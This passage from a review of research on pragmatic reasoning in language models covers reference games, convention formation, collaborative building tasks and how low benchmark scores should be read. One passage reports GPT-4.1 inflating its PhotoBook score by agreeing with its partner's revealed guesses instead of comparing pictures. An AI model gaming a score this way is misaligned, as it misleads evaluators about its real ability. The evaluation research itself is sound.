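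Giving the models exact records of what had physically happened in SpatialToM's scenes raised accuracy from 61.1% to 87.1%. About two-thirds of the errors disappeared when the models no longer had to work out events from images. This is a much larger role for perception than Prunty and colleagues' text version suggests, but the two tests are very different. Only about 4% of SpatialToM's 1,172 questions are about which object a partner is referring to, and others are about directions, routes or what someone can see from a given position.

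Yin and colleagues also studied how models planned with a partner. The models could attribute knowledge to the partner when prompted, but did not reliably use this ability on their own when coordinating. This finding comes from a small qualitative study, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. But the study avoids one weakness of the block tasks, because the models had to plan without a question about visibility that could cue them.

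## What happens when partners talk over many turns?

When two people refer to the same things repeatedly, their descriptions get shorter and they make fewer mistakes. Recent models can use the history of a conversation to understand a partner, but their own descriptions usually stay long. A person paired with a model also does worse than two people paired together.

In the director task, Tom has to choose a cup after a single request, without asking any questions. In ordinary conversation he could ask "Which one?", and Maria could build on his question the next time she wanted that cup. Pairs can still go wrong over many turns because a player describes things badly, forgets what the pair called them, fails to repair a misunderstanding, or ignores what the partner already knows. Few studies separate all of these causes.

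### How people shorten a description

In 1964 Robert Krauss and Sidney Weinheimer published *Changes in reference phrases as a function of frequency of usage in social interaction*, an early experiment in which pairs of people talked repeatedly about figures that had no familiar names. The more often a pair referred to a figure, the shorter their phrase for it became.

Later versions of the task often use tangrams, figures made from simple geometric pieces. A director describes the figures one at a time, and a matcher, who can't see the director's arrangement, puts copies of them in the same order. The two talk freely, then repeat the task with the same figures in a new order. *Coordinating Beliefs in Conversation* (Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark, 1992) follows one figure through six rounds of such a game. The pair used 54 words and six turns on it in the first round, 11 words and two turns in the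 third, and four words and two turns in the sixth.

An older theory has trouble explaining why the descriptions shrank. Clark and Bangerter describe the account of the psychologist David Olson, in which a speaker chooses, on her own and in one step, a description just sufficient to single out the thing she means. If "the circle" and "the small figure" each fit more than one thing on display, she has to say "the small circle". On that account, a description should stay the same as long as the alternatives do. The tangrams were the same in every round, so the pair's shared history must have helped shorten the descriptions.

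Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, explained the shortening of descriptions by treating reference as joint work. The speaker offers a noun phrase, and if it isn't good enough, the partners repair, expand or replace it until both accept it. They try to minimize their combined effort, not just the speaker's. Ideally, the speaker offers a simple phrase and the listener accepts it by letting the conversation move on. First descriptions are long because a four-word one would probably lead to questions that take the pair more effort than the director saved.

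### Models in the same game

In *Talk Less, Interact Better*, Hua and Artzi (2024) had five vision-language models play a game with four similar photographs, each used six times. As speakers, GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Claude 3 Opus wrote longer descriptions as the game went on. When the prompt told them to use fewer words each time, they did, but they kept changing the words, so a listener had to interpret a new description each round. They settled on short, stable names only when the prompt spelled out both requirements. As a listener, GPT-4 improved over the game much as people do, so it could follow a partner's shorthand even though it didn't develop its own without explicit instructions.

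Those models are long out of date, but newer ones have the same difficulty. In *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation*, Hua, Wang and Artzi (2025) trained models on examples of people settling on shorter phrases. The models improved, even on tasks unlike the training examples, but still formed such conventions less than people do.

Tan, Prystawski and colleagues (2025), in *Context informs pragmatic interpretation in vision–language models*, examined what a listener needs from the earlier conversation. They used transcripts of ten games in which people described 12 tangrams over six rounds. Four open-weight models, including Gemma 3 27B and Qwen2.5-VL 32B, read each description and had to pick the figure it referred to. The score was the probability a model gave to the correct figure, and chance was 8.3%.

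The models were only slightly above chance without any earlier rounds, but reached about 80% accuracy when the prompt included the earlier rounds of the same game. People who read the same transcripts without having played the original games did much better than the models on the first descriptions they saw.

Earlier rounds from other games helped much less, leaving the models at 30–50%. The models also did badly when the prompt contained the right game but left out every earlier mention of the figure in question. So they gained mostly by finding an earlier description of the same figure and its answer. This shows successful use of memory, but gives little evidence that they could work out what a new description meant or learn how a particular pair tended to talk.

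The models' gains are also hard to compare with people's, because the models saw the right answer to every earlier round, while people learned only whether their own choice had been right.

### People and models as partners

These tests leave out repair because a model reading a transcript can't ask its partner a question. In *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) had partners type to each other freely. The director described 12 baskets, chosen because they had no obvious names, and the matcher had to pick them out of a larger set and put them in order. Each pair kept the same roles for four rounds. The model was OpenAI's GPT-5.2, with reasoning turned off so it would reply quickly. There were 32 pairs of people, 39 mixed pairs and 18 pairs of models. The word counts in the first and third rows of the table are rough.

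| Director | Matcher | Accuracy | Words per round | Turns per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 80%, rising to over 90% | 450 at first, falling by about 75 a round | Falling by about 4 a round |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 92%, falling to 77% | 1,355 at first, 1,384 at the end | About 30 throughout |
| GPT-5.2 | Person | 85%, falling by about 15 points a round | 900 at first, with no clear fall | Similar to human pairs at first, with no fall |
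| Person | GPT-5.2 | Lowest of the four at first, with no improvement | Highest of the four, with no clear fall | Highest of the four, falling by about 6 a round |

Only the human pairs became both more accurate and more efficient. One pair had settled on "scary rodent" as the name for a basket by the third round, and the matcher had contributed part of that name.

Pairs with a model as director began at least as accurately as the human pairs, so GPT-5.2's first descriptions were good enough. In some later rounds, it described the baskets in the wrong order or described the wrong basket. Zeng and colleagues attribute much of the fall in accuracy to these errors. Losing one's place in a list is a failure of memory or attention, and it would lower accuracy even if the director understood the partner perfectly.

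Repairing misunderstandings was a separate problem. In one game the model described a basket that the human matcher had already placed. When the matcher pointed this out, the model replied "Got it" and said the basket was correct for the current position, which led to another error. When GPT-5.2 played the matcher, it had the opposite problem and asked for confirmation almost every time, even when it didn't need to. Its instructions probably encouraged this, because the required reply format included a question to the director on every turn.

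The turn counts are poor evidence about the model pairs for a similar reason. The prompt told the director to describe one basket per message and wait for a reply, so 12 baskets take at least 24 turns, and a pair that started at 30 turns had little room to improve. The word counts are better evidence that the model didn't adapt to its partner, because the prompt didn't require it to describe a familiar basket as fully in round four as in round one.

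Zeng and colleagues also ran a few pairs of models with reasoning turned on. Fourth-round accuracy was 92% at the low and medium settings and 100% at the high one, compared with 77% without reasoning. They conclude that there was still no sign of common ground, because accuracy didn't rise steadily. But a single basket changes a round's accuracy by more than eight points, they ran each setting at most twice, and accuracy started near the ceiling. These runs suggest that reasoning prevents much of the decline in accuracy, although the descriptions stayed long.

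Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion about pairs of models in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*. They used tangrams and GPT-5 with low reasoning. The partners swapped roles every turn. The director sent a description, and then both partners saw the target and the matcher's choice. Each of ten figures came up once in each of five blocks.

| Pair | Accuracy, first block | Accuracy, last block | Words per description, first and last block |
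|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% | 93% | 20 and 6 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% | 99% | 58 and 56 |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54% | About 70% | About 30 in the last block |

In both studies, the models' descriptions hardly got shorter, but pairs became more accurate in only one. The difference in accuracy may come from the reasoning setting and from the feedback after every description, which let GPT-5 look up what the pair had called a figure and which answer had been right. The GPT-5 pairs also didn't have to keep track of a sequence of 12 baskets.

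People mostly used analogies, such as "the ice skater", while only 5% of the descriptions exchanged between copies of GPT-5 were purely analogical and most of the rest were partly or wholly geometric. Jones and colleagues therefore wrote a second prompt that told GPT-5 to use analogies and keep shortening its descriptions. With this prompt, a description might start with a "leaping dancer" and details of the head, arms and legs, and end as just "leaping dancer". Mixed pairs of a person and GPT-5 then wrote descriptions as short as those of human pairs. Their accuracy improved a little but stayed well below that of human pairs.

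Length and style therefore explain only part of the gap. Jones and colleagues suggest that two copies of a model share ways of interpreting a picture that a person and a model don't, so the ability to form conventions depends on the pair and not on one speaker. Zeng and colleagues' results fit this. GPT-5.2 did worse with Gemini 3 Pro or Claude Opus 4.5 than with its own copy, although there were only one or two games of each kind. As with clembench's self-play, a high score between copies is weak evidence of how a model would do with a different partner.

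### Finding the photographs two people share

In the basket and tangram games, only the director has information the partner needs. *The PhotoBook Dataset* (Haber, Baumgärtner and colleagues, 2019) presents PhotoBook, a game in which each player has information the other lacks. Each player sees a page of six similar photographs, only some of which are on both pages. The players chat to work out whether each of three highlighted photographs is on both pages or only one. A game has five pages, and photographs recur across them.

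Over 2,506 games, people labelled 28.6 of 30 pictures correctly on average, where guessing would give 15. They spent almost three minutes on the first page and about half as long on the last. One player first asked about "a boy with a teal coloured shirt with yellow" who was holding a bear in a red shirt. The partner later asked about "Boy with teal shirt and bear with red shirt?", and by the third mention the question was just "Teal shirt boy?"

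In a sample from ten games, descriptions fell from 10.0 words at first mention to 5.7 at the last. The number of content words, such as nouns and adjectives, barely changed, so people mostly dropped small words. Haber and colleagues trained a simple model to find the picture being discussed, and earlier descriptions helped it most with later mentions. A stranger who read only "Teal shirt boy?" would know what to look for but couldn't be sure which details the pair had already agreed on.

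In *Measuring How (Not Just Whether) VLMs Build Common Ground*, Imai, İnan and colleagues (2025) had each of three models play the first three rounds with a copy of itself, for 50 games per model. The highest possible score was 18, and guessing would earn 9.

| Players | Score | Words per game | Turns per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 16.6 | 338 | 74 |
| GPT-4.1 | 15.0 | 800 | 15 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.5 | 428 | 23 |
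| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 12.6 | 806 | 15 |

Human turns averaged fewer than five words, while GPT-4.1's averaged more than 50. People could correct each other after every few words, but GPT-4.1 listed everything it saw and left its partner to sort through the list. GPT-4.1 and Claude also scored worse from round to round, while people and GPT-4o-mini improved.

GPT-4.1's score of 15.0 came partly from agreeing with its partner instead of comparing pictures. The models often revealed their guesses during the conversation, and a partner then tended to give the same ones. This raises scores when both players happen to have the same right answers, as they did in 56 of 150 rounds. GPT-4.1 scored 1.1 points more (out of 6) in those rounds than in the others, while for people the difference was less than 0.1. If the players' right answers had never matched, GPT-4.1's total would have been about 13.8,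 close to GPT-4o-mini's published score, although copying inflated that one too. A prompt that warned against revealing guesses reduced GPT-4.1's advantage in matching rounds to about 0.3 points.

### Building from several partial views

Two studies from 2026 use a harder task with more players. Three directors each see one side of a coloured block structure, so none of them can work out the whole structure alone. A builder who can't see the structure has to reproduce it on a board. The models play in text, with the views written out for them.

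*CRAFT* (Nath, VanderHoeven and Krishnaswamy, 2026) tested 15 models as directors, each on 20 structures with 20 turns. The builder was always GPT-4o-mini. On each turn, one to three directors spoke, and the builder then placed or removed one block or asked for clarification. Before speaking, each director wrote private reasoning that the others couldn't see, so GPT-4o-mini, which was also the judge, could score the reasoning and the message separately. It rated how well the reasoning identified a missing block ("spatial grounding") and whether the message added something new and took account of the other directors ("mind modelling"). The progress score combines three measures of how closely the board matched the target.

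| Directors | Spatial grounding | Mind modelling | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven commercial models | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| Eight open-weight models | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.53 |

Models with stronger reasoning did not reliably coordinate better. Gemini 3 Flash made the most progress, at 0.68, but the small Mistral 7B came next at 0.63, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 0.29.

Nath and colleagues trace much of this to what they call correction spirals. More than 95% of the moves that would have helped were placements, but the weaker teams asked for blocks to be removed early in the game, before there were mistakes to correct. Directors who made more use of what only they could see gave more of these instructions. A block two squares long can look one square long from another side, so a director may object to a block that is in the right place. This is a failure of partner modelling, because the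 director hasn't considered that the others see the same block differently. Overall, the most common error was a simpler one, an instruction to put a block on the wrong layer.

The evidence for the ranking of models is weaker than the evidence for the spirals. The program offered the builder up to five moves that it had already checked against the target, so a builder could make progress by choosing from the list even if the directors were vague. Directors who gave detailed but conflicting advice might therefore do more harm than directors who said little of use. Running the game with uninformative directors would show how much of Mistral's score came from the list.

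*Flout at Your Own Risk* (VanderHoeven, Nath and Krishnaswamy, 2026) used the same simulator to test how much of the difficulty comes from private information. Many of its games began with part of the structure already built, so the table gives the increase in the share of blocks correctly placed. GPT-4.1-mini played every role.

| Set-up | Increase over 20 turns |
|---|---|
| One builder who sees all three sides | 62 points |
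| Three directors and a builder, who all see all three sides | 10 points |
| Three directors and a builder, with private views | 6 points |

Most of the loss appears when the models have to work as a team, even with no private information. VanderHoeven and colleagues blame noisy communication, but the lone builder also had a list of correct moves at each step, which the teams didn't. The two teams also differ by less than the uncertainty in the first team's result (10 points, plus or minus 4.6), so this comparison is weak evidence that private views make the task harder.

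The teams in the table could use a tool that estimated how much each director's instruction would help. Without it, the team with private views gained only 1 point. The tool in effect shows the builder which director to believe, so the builder can benefit from it without working out what anyone meant. Asking the builder to check whether instructions were true, relevant, clear and suitably informative, as Grice's maxims require, raised the gain from 6 to 9 points when the directors were GPT-4.1-mini, but made no clear difference when they were GPT-5.4-mini.

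VanderHoeven and colleagues also sorted the directors' failures by maxim. Wrong colours, sizes or layers did the most damage. Irrelevant instructions came next, which they measured by looking at directors who kept asking for changes after their own side was finished. Longer messages led to more failed moves for a GPT-4.1-mini builder but had no clear effect on a GPT-5.4-mini one. Giving two instructions at once had little effect. A capable listener can recover from a muddled description but cannot work out the right colour when the speaker gives the wrong one.

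### Hints for one partner only

In all these games a clearer message is better, but *Beneath the Surface* (Ahuja, Li and Lampinen, 2026) tested models on a game in which a message can be too clear. Four players hold cards with pictures. One player, the storyteller, secretly picks a card and gives a clue. The others add cards of their own, then guess which card was the storyteller's. The storyteller scores only if some players guess right and others don't.

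Most models gave clues that everyone understood. For a picture of a many-headed dragon, GPT-5 gave the clue "Too many heads of department". Gemini 2.5 Pro, the overall winner, gave clues that were too obvious 59% of the time, and GPT-5 did so 75% of the time. Remembering earlier rounds made little difference, so memory wasn't the main problem. The models could describe a card well but had trouble judging how the other players would interpret the description.

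Common ground can help a model give clues that its partner understands but its opponents don't. Ahuja and colleagues gave two copies of a model the same set of stories, told each that the other had them, and had them play against two models without the stories. For a card with a turkey on it, Gemini 2.5 Pro alluded to a Thanksgiving dinner in one story, which only its partner could recognise. The share of obvious clues fell by 30–50% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but even these models scored only about half of what a perfect storyteller would. Often the storyteller referred to a story its partner knew but overlooked that the other players could infer the card without having read it.

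The next experiment tested whether models would notice common ground without being told about it. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 both had the stories and could remember the last three rounds, but only some games had prompts stating that they shared them.

"Awareness" in the table is the proportion of cases in which a model's written reasoning showed that it knew about the sharing. The highest possible storytelling score was about 11.

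| Model | Prompt mentions the sharing | Clues that use a story | Awareness | Storytelling score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 96% | 96% | 5.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 83% | 5% | 6.0 |
| GPT-5 | Yes | 93% | 91% | 4.8 |
| GPT-5 | No | 20% | 10% | 1.2 |

Without the hint, GPT-5 mostly stopped using the stories, and its score fell sharply. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept using them and did as well as before, but its written reasoning almost never indicated that another player knew them too. Ahuja and colleagues think the stories in its prompt simply influenced its clues. If so, it scored 6.0 because those clues happened to suit its partner. The evidence comes from written reasoning, so a model that relied on the shared stories without writing about them would also count as unaware.

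## What can a low or zero score show?

A low score shows that something went wrong between the prompt and the scoring program, but the cause may have little to do with pragmatic reasoning. For example, GPT-5.5 moved the right block in none of 12 scenes in the test by Zhang and colleagues, but chose the right block in 93% of replies to a similar request from Guo and colleagues. GPT-5.5 could therefore work out what a director meant, despite scoring zero on the first test.

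A zero score shows that a model lacks pragmatic reasoning only if five conditions hold. Each has failed in at least one experiment, and an easy check would usually have caught the problem.

| What has to be true | A case where it was false or doubtful | A cheap check |
|---|---|---|
| The task draws on pragmatic reasoning | With grids of coloured squares, models repeated whichever position word appeared in the conversation | Score the rounds where the description literally fits only one object separately |
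| The model understood the task as the researcher meant it | GPT-5.6 Terra chose the hidden block in 4% of replies, but in 92% when the prompt also asked what the director could see | Reword the question and see whether the score moves |
| The model could meet the task's other demands | GPT-5.2 lost its place in a sequence of 12 baskets | Run the same task with no partner to consider |
| The scoring program read the answer correctly | Luminous answered "yes" or "no" in private/shared but left out the tag, so none of its episodes counted | Read 20 of the replies that scored nothing |
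| There were enough separate trials | clembench had 20 episodes per condition to test whether similar grids are harder | Work out which true success rates fit the score, and add scenes of a different kind |

A low score counts against a model's pragmatic reasoning only if a model with that ability would pass when it met the task's other demands. A high score counts in its favour only if a model without the ability would fail. In clembench's grid game, a listener could win every time by choosing the fullest grid, so a high score is weak evidence of pragmatic reasoning. A low score from a pair still means that something went wrong, because a listener who understood a good description would also win.

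Understanding the task is a special problem in these tests because it also takes pragmatic reasoning. The model has to work out what the researcher wants from the prompt's wording and context. Mayn and Demberg excluded 25 of the 300 recruits from their reference game for misunderstanding what the limits on messages meant. It isn't obvious that they should have, if the aim was to find out how well people work out what others mean.

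The hidden-block choices have the same problem if, as Guo and colleagues suggest, they came from a sensible reading of the experimenter's two questions. A fair way to tell whether the prompt or the model is at fault is to give the same prompt to people. If they disagree about what it means, the prompt is ambiguous and we can conclude little from the model's error. If nearly everyone reads it the same way, the misreading counts against the model.

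### No valid answer, chance and below chance

Low scores come in three kinds that call for different conclusions, and benchmarks often report them as the same number.

A model that produces no valid answer has failed to follow the format, and its ability remains untested. In 2023, four models aborted every episode of clembench's reference game for this reason. Momentè and colleagues had the same problem with a planning test, where a program had to extract answers from a strict format. Their eight models scored close to 0, so they switched to a version with five worked examples in the prompt. Reports should exclude missing answers from the accuracy figure and give their number beside it.

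A score at chance means the model's answers carried no information about which option was right. The model may have ignored the speaker, been unable to see the objects, not known the language well enough or not understood the question, and the score would be the same in each case. GPT-4 Turbo scored at chance on the reference game in Telugu but did well in English, so its Telugu result is an example of the language problem.

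A score reliably below chance is more informative. A model that is wrong nearly every time must be responding to something that separates the right answer from the others. In the scenes by Zhang and colleagues, the nine models chose the hidden block 78% of the time when asked directly for the move. Random errors would have fallen on the other wrong block about as often, so the models must have seen the blocks, compared their sizes and understood "largest" or "smallest". Their errors suggest that they followed a rule of interpreting the words from their own view.

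Some scoring rules hide this difference. In private/shared, clembench replaces a negative kappa with 0. A model that took "Does the agent know?" to mean "Is this still secret?" could track every disclosure perfectly and still answer every probe wrongly, for a kappa of −1. Its quality score would be 0, the same as that of a model that always answers "no". The raw kappa would reveal the first model's misunderstanding, which one sentence in the prompt might fix.

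### Zero out of twelve

The probability that a model guessing among three equally likely choices misses 12 times in a row is (2/3)¹², or about 0.8%. Seven of the nine models that Zhang and colleagues tested scored 0 of 12 on the direct request to move a block. Chance can't explain seven such scores, so the models must have made a systematic error.

The 0.8% figure is for a single guess per scene, but Zhang and colleagues took the majority of three answers. A model that guessed afresh each time would get at least two of the three right in about 26% of scenes, and would score 0 of 12 about 2.7% of the time. That is still unlikely for one model, and the chance that it would happen to seven is negligible.

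A model can score zero on a test even if its true success rate is above zero. If it would get a proportion p of similar scenes right in the long run, it scores 0 of 12 with probability (1 − p)¹², which falls to 5% when p is about 22%. So at the usual 95% level, a score of 0 of 12 rules out success rates above about 22% but not lower ones. With no successes in 160 scenes, the limit would be about 2%.

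Both calculations assume that the scenes are independent, so that failing one doesn't change the chance of failing the next. That isn't plausible for 12 scenes from one template, which share a table, a partition, a director on the far side and nearly the same sentence. If the wording leads a model to answer from its own view in one scene, it will probably do so in all of them.

Survey statisticians use a rough formula in which n results with an average correlation of ρ count as about n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent results. With ρ at 0.5, the 12 scenes count as fewer than two, and the upper limit on the success rate rises from 22% to about 80%. Nobody can estimate ρ from a row of zeros, because the scores would be the same whether the model failed each scene for a separate reason or all of them for the same reason.

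Changing the template moved GPT-5.5's score by far more than the 22 points of uncertainty within the first template. The 12 scenes are good evidence that this prompt reliably produces an egocentric error in models from several companies, but weak evidence about how those models would handle a director in general. Three scenes from each of four templates would cost the same to run and show much more.

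### Which abilities go with a high score?

A test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is supposed to measure. One way to check this is to compare its scores with those on other tests. If the private/shared task measures theory of mind, models that do well on it should also do well on other theory of mind tests, and its scores should correlate more strongly with those tests than with tests of other abilities.

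Momentè and colleagues made this comparison in 2025 with the eight open-weight models they ran on clembench's games. They used Kendall's tau, which measures how closely two tests agree in ranking the same models. Tau is 1 if both tests put every pair of models in the same order, and 0 if as many pairs disagree as agree. The table gives some of the results.

| Separate test | How the researchers scored it | Correlation with private/shared |
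|---|---|---|
| Emotional intelligence | Written answers | 0.98 |
| Instruction following | Written answers | 0.69 |
| Working memory | Written answers | 0.62 |
| Commonsense reasoning | Probabilities of fixed answers | 0.52 |
| Pragmatics | Probabilities of fixed answers | 0.33 |
| Theory of mind | Probabilities of fixed answers | 0.33 |
| Causal reasoning | Written answers | 0.25 |
| Planning | Written answers | 0.18 |

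Only the top three are statistically significant. The working memory test shows a series of letters and asks whether each one matches the letter three places back. The pragmatics test has multiple-choice questions about topics such as irony, metaphor and indirect requests. Private/shared appears to rank models by how well they follow instructions and remember recent text. This fits the design of the game, since the model only has to look back through the conversation and use the right tag.

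Part of the link with instruction following comes from how the combined score is defined, since a model that omits the tag scores low even if it identifies exactly what the agent knows.

Eight models are too few to say much more. They make 28 pairs, and a correlation of 0.33 means that about 18 pairs came in the same order on both tests and nine in the opposite order. A correlation of 0.69 means about 23 and four. The difference between "goes with instruction following" and "doesn't go with theory of mind" therefore comes from about five pairs. With eight models, a correlation has to reach roughly 0.6 to count as significant, so 0.33 could reflect no relationship or a fairly strong one. Larger models also tend to do better on many tests, which can produce a correlation between unrelated abilities.

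The problem may also lie in the comparison tests. The theory of mind score comes from SimpleToM's questions about what a character knows. Saxena and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B, one of the smallest of the eight models, answered 99.4% of those correctly. If most of the models scored near the top, their order would be largely noise, and no other test could correlate with it. The scoring method may matter too. All three tests that correlated significantly required the model to write its answers, as private/shared does, but so did causal reasoning and planning, which showed little relationship.

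The correlation of 0.98 with emotional intelligence is the oddest result. In that test, a model reads a short dialogue and rates how strongly a character feels each of four emotions. This seems unlikely to be almost the same ability as remembering whether a travel agent has heard the destination. The scores more likely correlate because both tests require a model to keep producing usable answers in a fixed format. Momentè and colleagues call their analysis speculative and say the tests they used may not measure the intended abilities in language models.

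### Winning because an opponent broke a rule

A much larger data set raises the same doubt about rankings in games. *MINDGAMES* (2026) analyses a competition at the NeurIPS 2025 machine learning conference, to which 76 teams submitted 944 agents. The organisers chose four games that require reasoning about other players. The closest to a reference game is Codenames, in which one player gives a one-word clue and a number, and a teammate guesses which words on a board of 25 the clue refers to. In Secret Mafia, six players with secret roles try to vote each other out. In Colonel Blotto, players secretly divide troops among battlefields. The fourth game is a three-player prisoner's dilemma.

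The table shows how many games in the final stage contained at least one invalid move.

| Game | Games with an invalid move | What the program does |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0% | Replaces the move with "cooperate" |
| Colonel Blotto | 8.5% | Allows one retry, then ends the game |
| Codenames | 38.6% | Ends the game at once |
| Secret Mafia | 50.3% | Allows one retry, and corrects many errors without comment |

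Part of the difference comes from the programs rather than the players. The prisoner's dilemma has a perfect record because its program never counts an invalid move as an error.

In Codenames, every error was an illegal clue that revealed a hidden word. No teammate could misunderstand such a clue, but it ends the game, and the loss counts the same in the ranking as one caused by a clue that nobody could interpret. The top-ranked small agent played 69 games. Its opponents' illegal clues ended 34 of them, its own ended four, and only 31 ran without an error. The agent ranked second ended 17 of its 69 games with its own illegal clues, so its rank can't be a clean measure of how well it predicted what a teammate would understand.

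Errors were a bigger problem in Secret Mafia. Opponents of the top-ranked small agent made errors in 129 of its 130 games, and 61 games ended because of them. The games that ended early typically lasted fewer than three turns, compared with eight to 12 for a full game, so players had little time to deceive or detect anyone. As a rule of thumb, the organisers propose that if more than about 30% of games contain an error and the typical failed game ends before half its normal length, the ranking mainly shows who survived other players' mistakes.

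This rule would be useful for clembench too, where the share of episodes played already gives the first of the two numbers. It doesn't help when an agent ranks higher by adding ordinary code that rejects illegal clues, as one of the stronger entries did. That is sensible engineering, but the higher score doesn't show that the agent reasons any better about a teammate.

### Performance and competence

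Researchers disagree about how much these complications should excuse a model's failure. The disagreement concerns the distinction the linguist Noam Chomsky made in 1965 between competence, the ability someone has, and performance, what they do on a particular occasion. For example, a fluent speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" knows the past tense of "swim" but has made a slip.

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that researchers should distinguish performance from competence in machines, as psychologists do in babies and animals. Babies seem to know that unsupported things fall, since they stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one resting on a surface. They still drop their toys, apparently because they can't control their hands.

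The distinction doesn't account for every failure. Chimpanzees can't pronounce English words, so researchers taught one of them, Nim Chimpsky, American Sign Language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. Because he failed even without having to speak, Firestone thinks we can be more confident that chimpanzees lack the ability. Firestone also gives a similar example for machines. Image-recognition networks that could tell whether two shapes were touching stayed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same, which people find trivial. No difference in test conditions seemed to explain this failure.

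Zhang and colleagues used scenes without a partition as controls, which makes poor vision an unlikely explanation for the low scores. But these controls did not vary the wording of the request, and a later study showed that wording was one factor that affected the results.

A fair comparison also requires judging people and models by the same standard. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) asks whether researchers may dismiss human errors as slips while treating a model's errors as a lack of ability. In the director task, adults reach for the hidden object in about a fifth of the critical trials, and in nearly half of them in some computer versions. Researchers do not usually conclude that these adults lack theory of mind. Drawing that conclusion about a model with a similar error rate requires a further reason, though a model that errs in every trial behaves differently from the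 average adult.

Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, measured how much the form of a test matters by giving 13 open-weight models the same problems in a more demanding and a less demanding form. In one problem, the model must work out the price of a coat that is $10 cheaper than a chair, when buying both comes to $13. In the more demanding form, the model had to write the answer, $1.50. In the less demanding form, the researchers compared the probabilities the model gave to the right answer and to a tempting wrong one.

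In Hu and Frank's tests, models generally scored higher on the less demanding form, and in most model families the gap was larger for smaller models. The link between model size and the gap was statistically significant in three of the four areas tested. One model also showed signs of an ability earlier in its training when tested with the less demanding form. Hu and Frank point out that a less demanding test isn't a more lenient one. Bigger numbers make an arithmetic test harder, but turning the sums into word problems also makes it a test of reading.

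Hu and Frank's result suggests that an 8-billion-parameter model that scores near zero in private/shared may be capable of more than its score shows, because the task also requires it to handle two tags at once. This explanation is less likely to apply to the largest models, because the gap shrank as models grew. But Hu and Frank didn't test pragmatic reasoning or any model with more than 70 billion parameters, and one extra question raised GPT-5.6 Terra's score by 88 points, so the scores of much newer models can still depend heavily on the form of a test.

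Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, take the argument furthest. They object that researchers readily say a model succeeded without having the ability, but rarely consider that it failed despite having it. They describe three things that can hide an ability:

- Extra demands of the task, such as having to judge a sentence's grammar in words when the model's own probabilities already favour the correct one.
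- Too little computation before the answer. GPT-5.2's results with baskets fit this, since pairs of copies did better in the last round with reasoning turned on.
- Interference inside the model. Networks trained on a type of arithmetic can develop a general method and still give wrong answers for a while, because answers they memorised earlier get in the way.

Millière and Rathkopf accept an extra demand as an excuse for failure only if it is conceptually independent of the ability under test. This is a good rule, but it is harder to apply to pragmatic reasoning than to grammar. When Guo and colleagues told the models what the director meant, they did part of the inference for them, so the drop in errors doesn't show that an extra demand had been hiding the ability. Telling the digit on a block apart from the block's size does count as an extra demand, because it has nothing to do with the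 director.

### Abilities that fail under small changes

Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, places the burden of proof on those who claim that models have theory of mind. Michal Kosinski had found that GPT-3.5 could pass tests such as a story in which Sam reads the label "chocolate" on a bag of popcorn but can't see inside. GPT-3.5 correctly continued that Sam believes the bag is full of chocolate. Ullman then changed the story so that Sam should no longer believe the label.

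| Change to the story | Probability GPT-3.5 gave to "chocolate" |
|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | 95% |
| Sam can't read | 98% |
| A friend whom Sam believes has told her it holds popcorn | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% |

Ullman argues that failures like these should outweigh a high average. He gives the example of a machine that solves 100 problems like 5 × 5 but fails on 213 × 261. It would be wrong, he says, to call this machine 99% of the way to knowing multiplication, because the failure suggests that it memorised the easy answers. He recommends starting from a strong presumption that a language model lacks theory of mind.

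Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2024), in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, reached a similar conclusion from six tasks. Models showed some theory of mind, but it was "far from being robust". Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioners' posture.

The multiplication example is not decisive, because many people who know how to multiply would also get 213 × 261 wrong in their heads and right on paper. What a failure shows depends on what kind of failure it is. The popcorn failures are more informative. A person who understood the story would not find the transparent bag any harder, and GPT-3.5's answers are what one would expect from a model that links the label to the belief and ignores the rest.

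Sensitivity to small prompt changes also makes failures weaker evidence. In an earlier version of the paper, Ullman reported that another answer about the transparent bag had flipped to "chocolate", then traced the error to a stray double space in the prompt. GPT-3.5 answered correctly with a single space. If an extra space can turn a success into a failure, a single failure is as unreliable as a single success, and we can learn much only from a pattern over many variations. The four changes in the table form such a pattern. The results concern a model from 2022 or early 2023, so they are now useful for their method.

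The two sides are partly answering different questions. Firestone, Hu and Frank, and Millière and Rathkopf ask whether a model has an ability that a better test would reveal. Ullman, and Shapira and colleagues, ask whether its successes would continue if the circumstances changed. GPT-5.6 Terra interpreted a director correctly in 91% of replies to one prompt but only 6% after one added question, so it can do this but can't be relied on to do it. Saying only that it has or lacks pragmatic reasoning would omit part of this result.

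### Predicting a partner and responding to one

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that most theory of mind benchmarks test the wrong thing. They distinguish literal theory of mind, the ability to predict what others will do, from functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt one's actions to them. Their simplest experiment is 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against an opponent that always plays the same move. A win earns 1 point, a draw 0 and a loss −1, so a player who notices the pattern can average almost 1 point per round.

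Each model's result is the average number of points per round by which it fell short of the best possible play. Random play falls short by 1.

| Player | Correct predictions of the opponent's move | Shortfall if it had acted on its predictions | Actual shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 92% | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| Falcon 40B | 96% | 0.06 | 0.97 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 97% | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| A simple learning program | 97% | 0.04 | 0.08 |

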